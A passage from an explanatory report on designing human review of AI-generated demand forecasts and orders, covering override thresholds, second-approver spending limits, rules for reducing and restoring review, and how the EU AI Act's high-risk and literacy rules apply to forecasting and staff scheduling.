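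### Limits on changes and spending

Some researchers have proposed a minimum size for adjustments, because small ones often make the forecast worse. But if the minimum is 10 percent, a planner who wants to add 6 percent may enter 10 to meet it, which would also make the forecast worse. Ten percent is also only one box for an item that sells 10 boxes, but 1,000 boxes for an item that sells 10,000. It makes more sense to set the minimum in boxes, based on the item's usual forecast error.

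Van Hove (2024), in *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*, would rather warn planners about an override than ban it. Software would identify the kinds of override that tend not to help, such as small increases, and prompt the planner to reconsider before entering one. Van Hove works for a software company and gives no test results, but the idea would be easy to test by showing the warning for a random half of such overrides.

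Requiring planners to give a reason for each change provides the categories for the regression. The list of reasons should be short, and one reason per change is probably enough. The retailer studied by Brau and colleagues also let planners give a secondary reason, but found these too vague to use. To avoid making approval the easier choice, a company could also ask for a brief reason for a random sample of approvals, such as which source the planner checked.

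Requiring a second person to approve orders above a spending limit is meant to catch rare, expensive mistakes. Unlike the budget caps that blocked ordering agents' extreme orders in simulations, this limit lets a large order through if the second person agrees. It should apply to the planner's overrides as well as the model's orders, and to the month's total for each item. Otherwise, someone could avoid the second approval by splitting an order of 12,000 into two of 6,000. A lower limit suits goods that lose their value quickly, because the purchase price is only a rough guide to the risk. For example, ordinary tablets worth 10,000 will sell eventually, but 4,000 worth of the holiday edition may not.

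A second approver catches more errors only if she checks for herself. If two people each catch 60 percent of serious errors independently, 16 percent get past both. If the second person signs whatever the first has signed, 40 percent get through. The second approver should therefore see the customer's e-mail or the contract before she sees her colleague's decision. She also needs a deadline and a deputy, because an order with a five-week lead time can't wait for her to return from vacation.

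### When to reduce review and when to restore it

A company can use its measurements to decide which orders still need a planner. In the earlier example, an order was worth reviewing if its chance of being seriously wrong was above about 1.7 percent. Suppose the planner checks n randomly chosen orders from a low-risk group and finds no serious errors. If she catches a share c of such errors, the true rate is, with about 95 percent confidence, below

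3 / (n × c)

With a catch rate of 60 percent and 300 orders, this is 3 / 180, or 1.7 percent, which is just low enough for the company to stop routine review of that group. If the company had ignored the errors she misses, it would have stopped after about 180 orders, when the rate could still have been as high as 2.8 percent.

Review should be restored more quickly than it is reduced. It should resume at once when a new version of the model is introduced, since the old record describes a different model. It should also resume after a change of supplier or more than one serious error in a month's random sample. Writing these rules down in advance helps because managers will want to review everything again after a costly mistake and may want to review nothing after a quiet year.

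The share of forecasts that nobody changes is a poor basis for such decisions, because it also rises when planners stop checking the forecasts. Kraft Heinz tracks this share, and Van Hove recommends it as an incentive for data scientists to improve their models.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. It lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, and whether a system is on it depends on the system's intended purpose. Adding a human approver doesn't take a system off the list. Demand planning isn't on the list, so the wholesaler wouldn't breach the oversight duty by letting a language model forecast demand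 for tablets and order them without review.

Like other companies that use AI, the wholesaler does have a lighter duty to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened this rule, which used to require companies to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

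Companies that supply water, gas, heating or electricity are more likely to fall under the high-risk rules, because AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure is high-risk. Under the 2026 regulation, software has no safety function if its only purpose is to improve performance or efficiency. A system that forecasts gas demand to lower purchasing costs would probably stay outside the high-risk rules, while one meant to prevent a dangerous loss of pressure probably would not.

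Staff scheduling is the related use most likely to be covered. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a retail or logistics company whose AI assigns shifts using punctuality, missed shifts, refused offers and managers' ratings. That system is high-risk because it evaluates workers and affects their pay. A system that assigns work only by workers' stated availability, or by whether they hold a forklift permit, falls outside the rule on allocating tasks by personal behavior. It could still be high-risk if it significantly changes workers' terms, such as their pay.

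A demand forecast can become part of a high-risk system. The guidelines treat linked AI systems as one if together they serve a high-risk purpose, and they mention agents specifically. A forecast that the wholesaler uses to buy tablets is separate from staffing. If the same agent also turns the forecast into shifts and picks the workers by their ratings, the company should expect the high-risk rules to cover the combination. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026) adds that companies outside the EU must also comply if their AI's output is used in the EU.

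The EU postponed these high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for employment and the other listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. The Commission's examples come from a consultation draft, so the final guidelines may differ.

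Measuring the review can raise a legal question, because the employment rules cover AI that monitors or evaluates workers' performance. A spreadsheet that subtracts one forecast error from another is hardly AI, but software that learns each planner's bias and sends her manager a ranking might well be covered. The draft guidelines are more lenient toward systems that support workers without pressing them to produce more and that report only to those workers. Giving a planner a private record of her own overrides and their results would probably not make the system high-risk.
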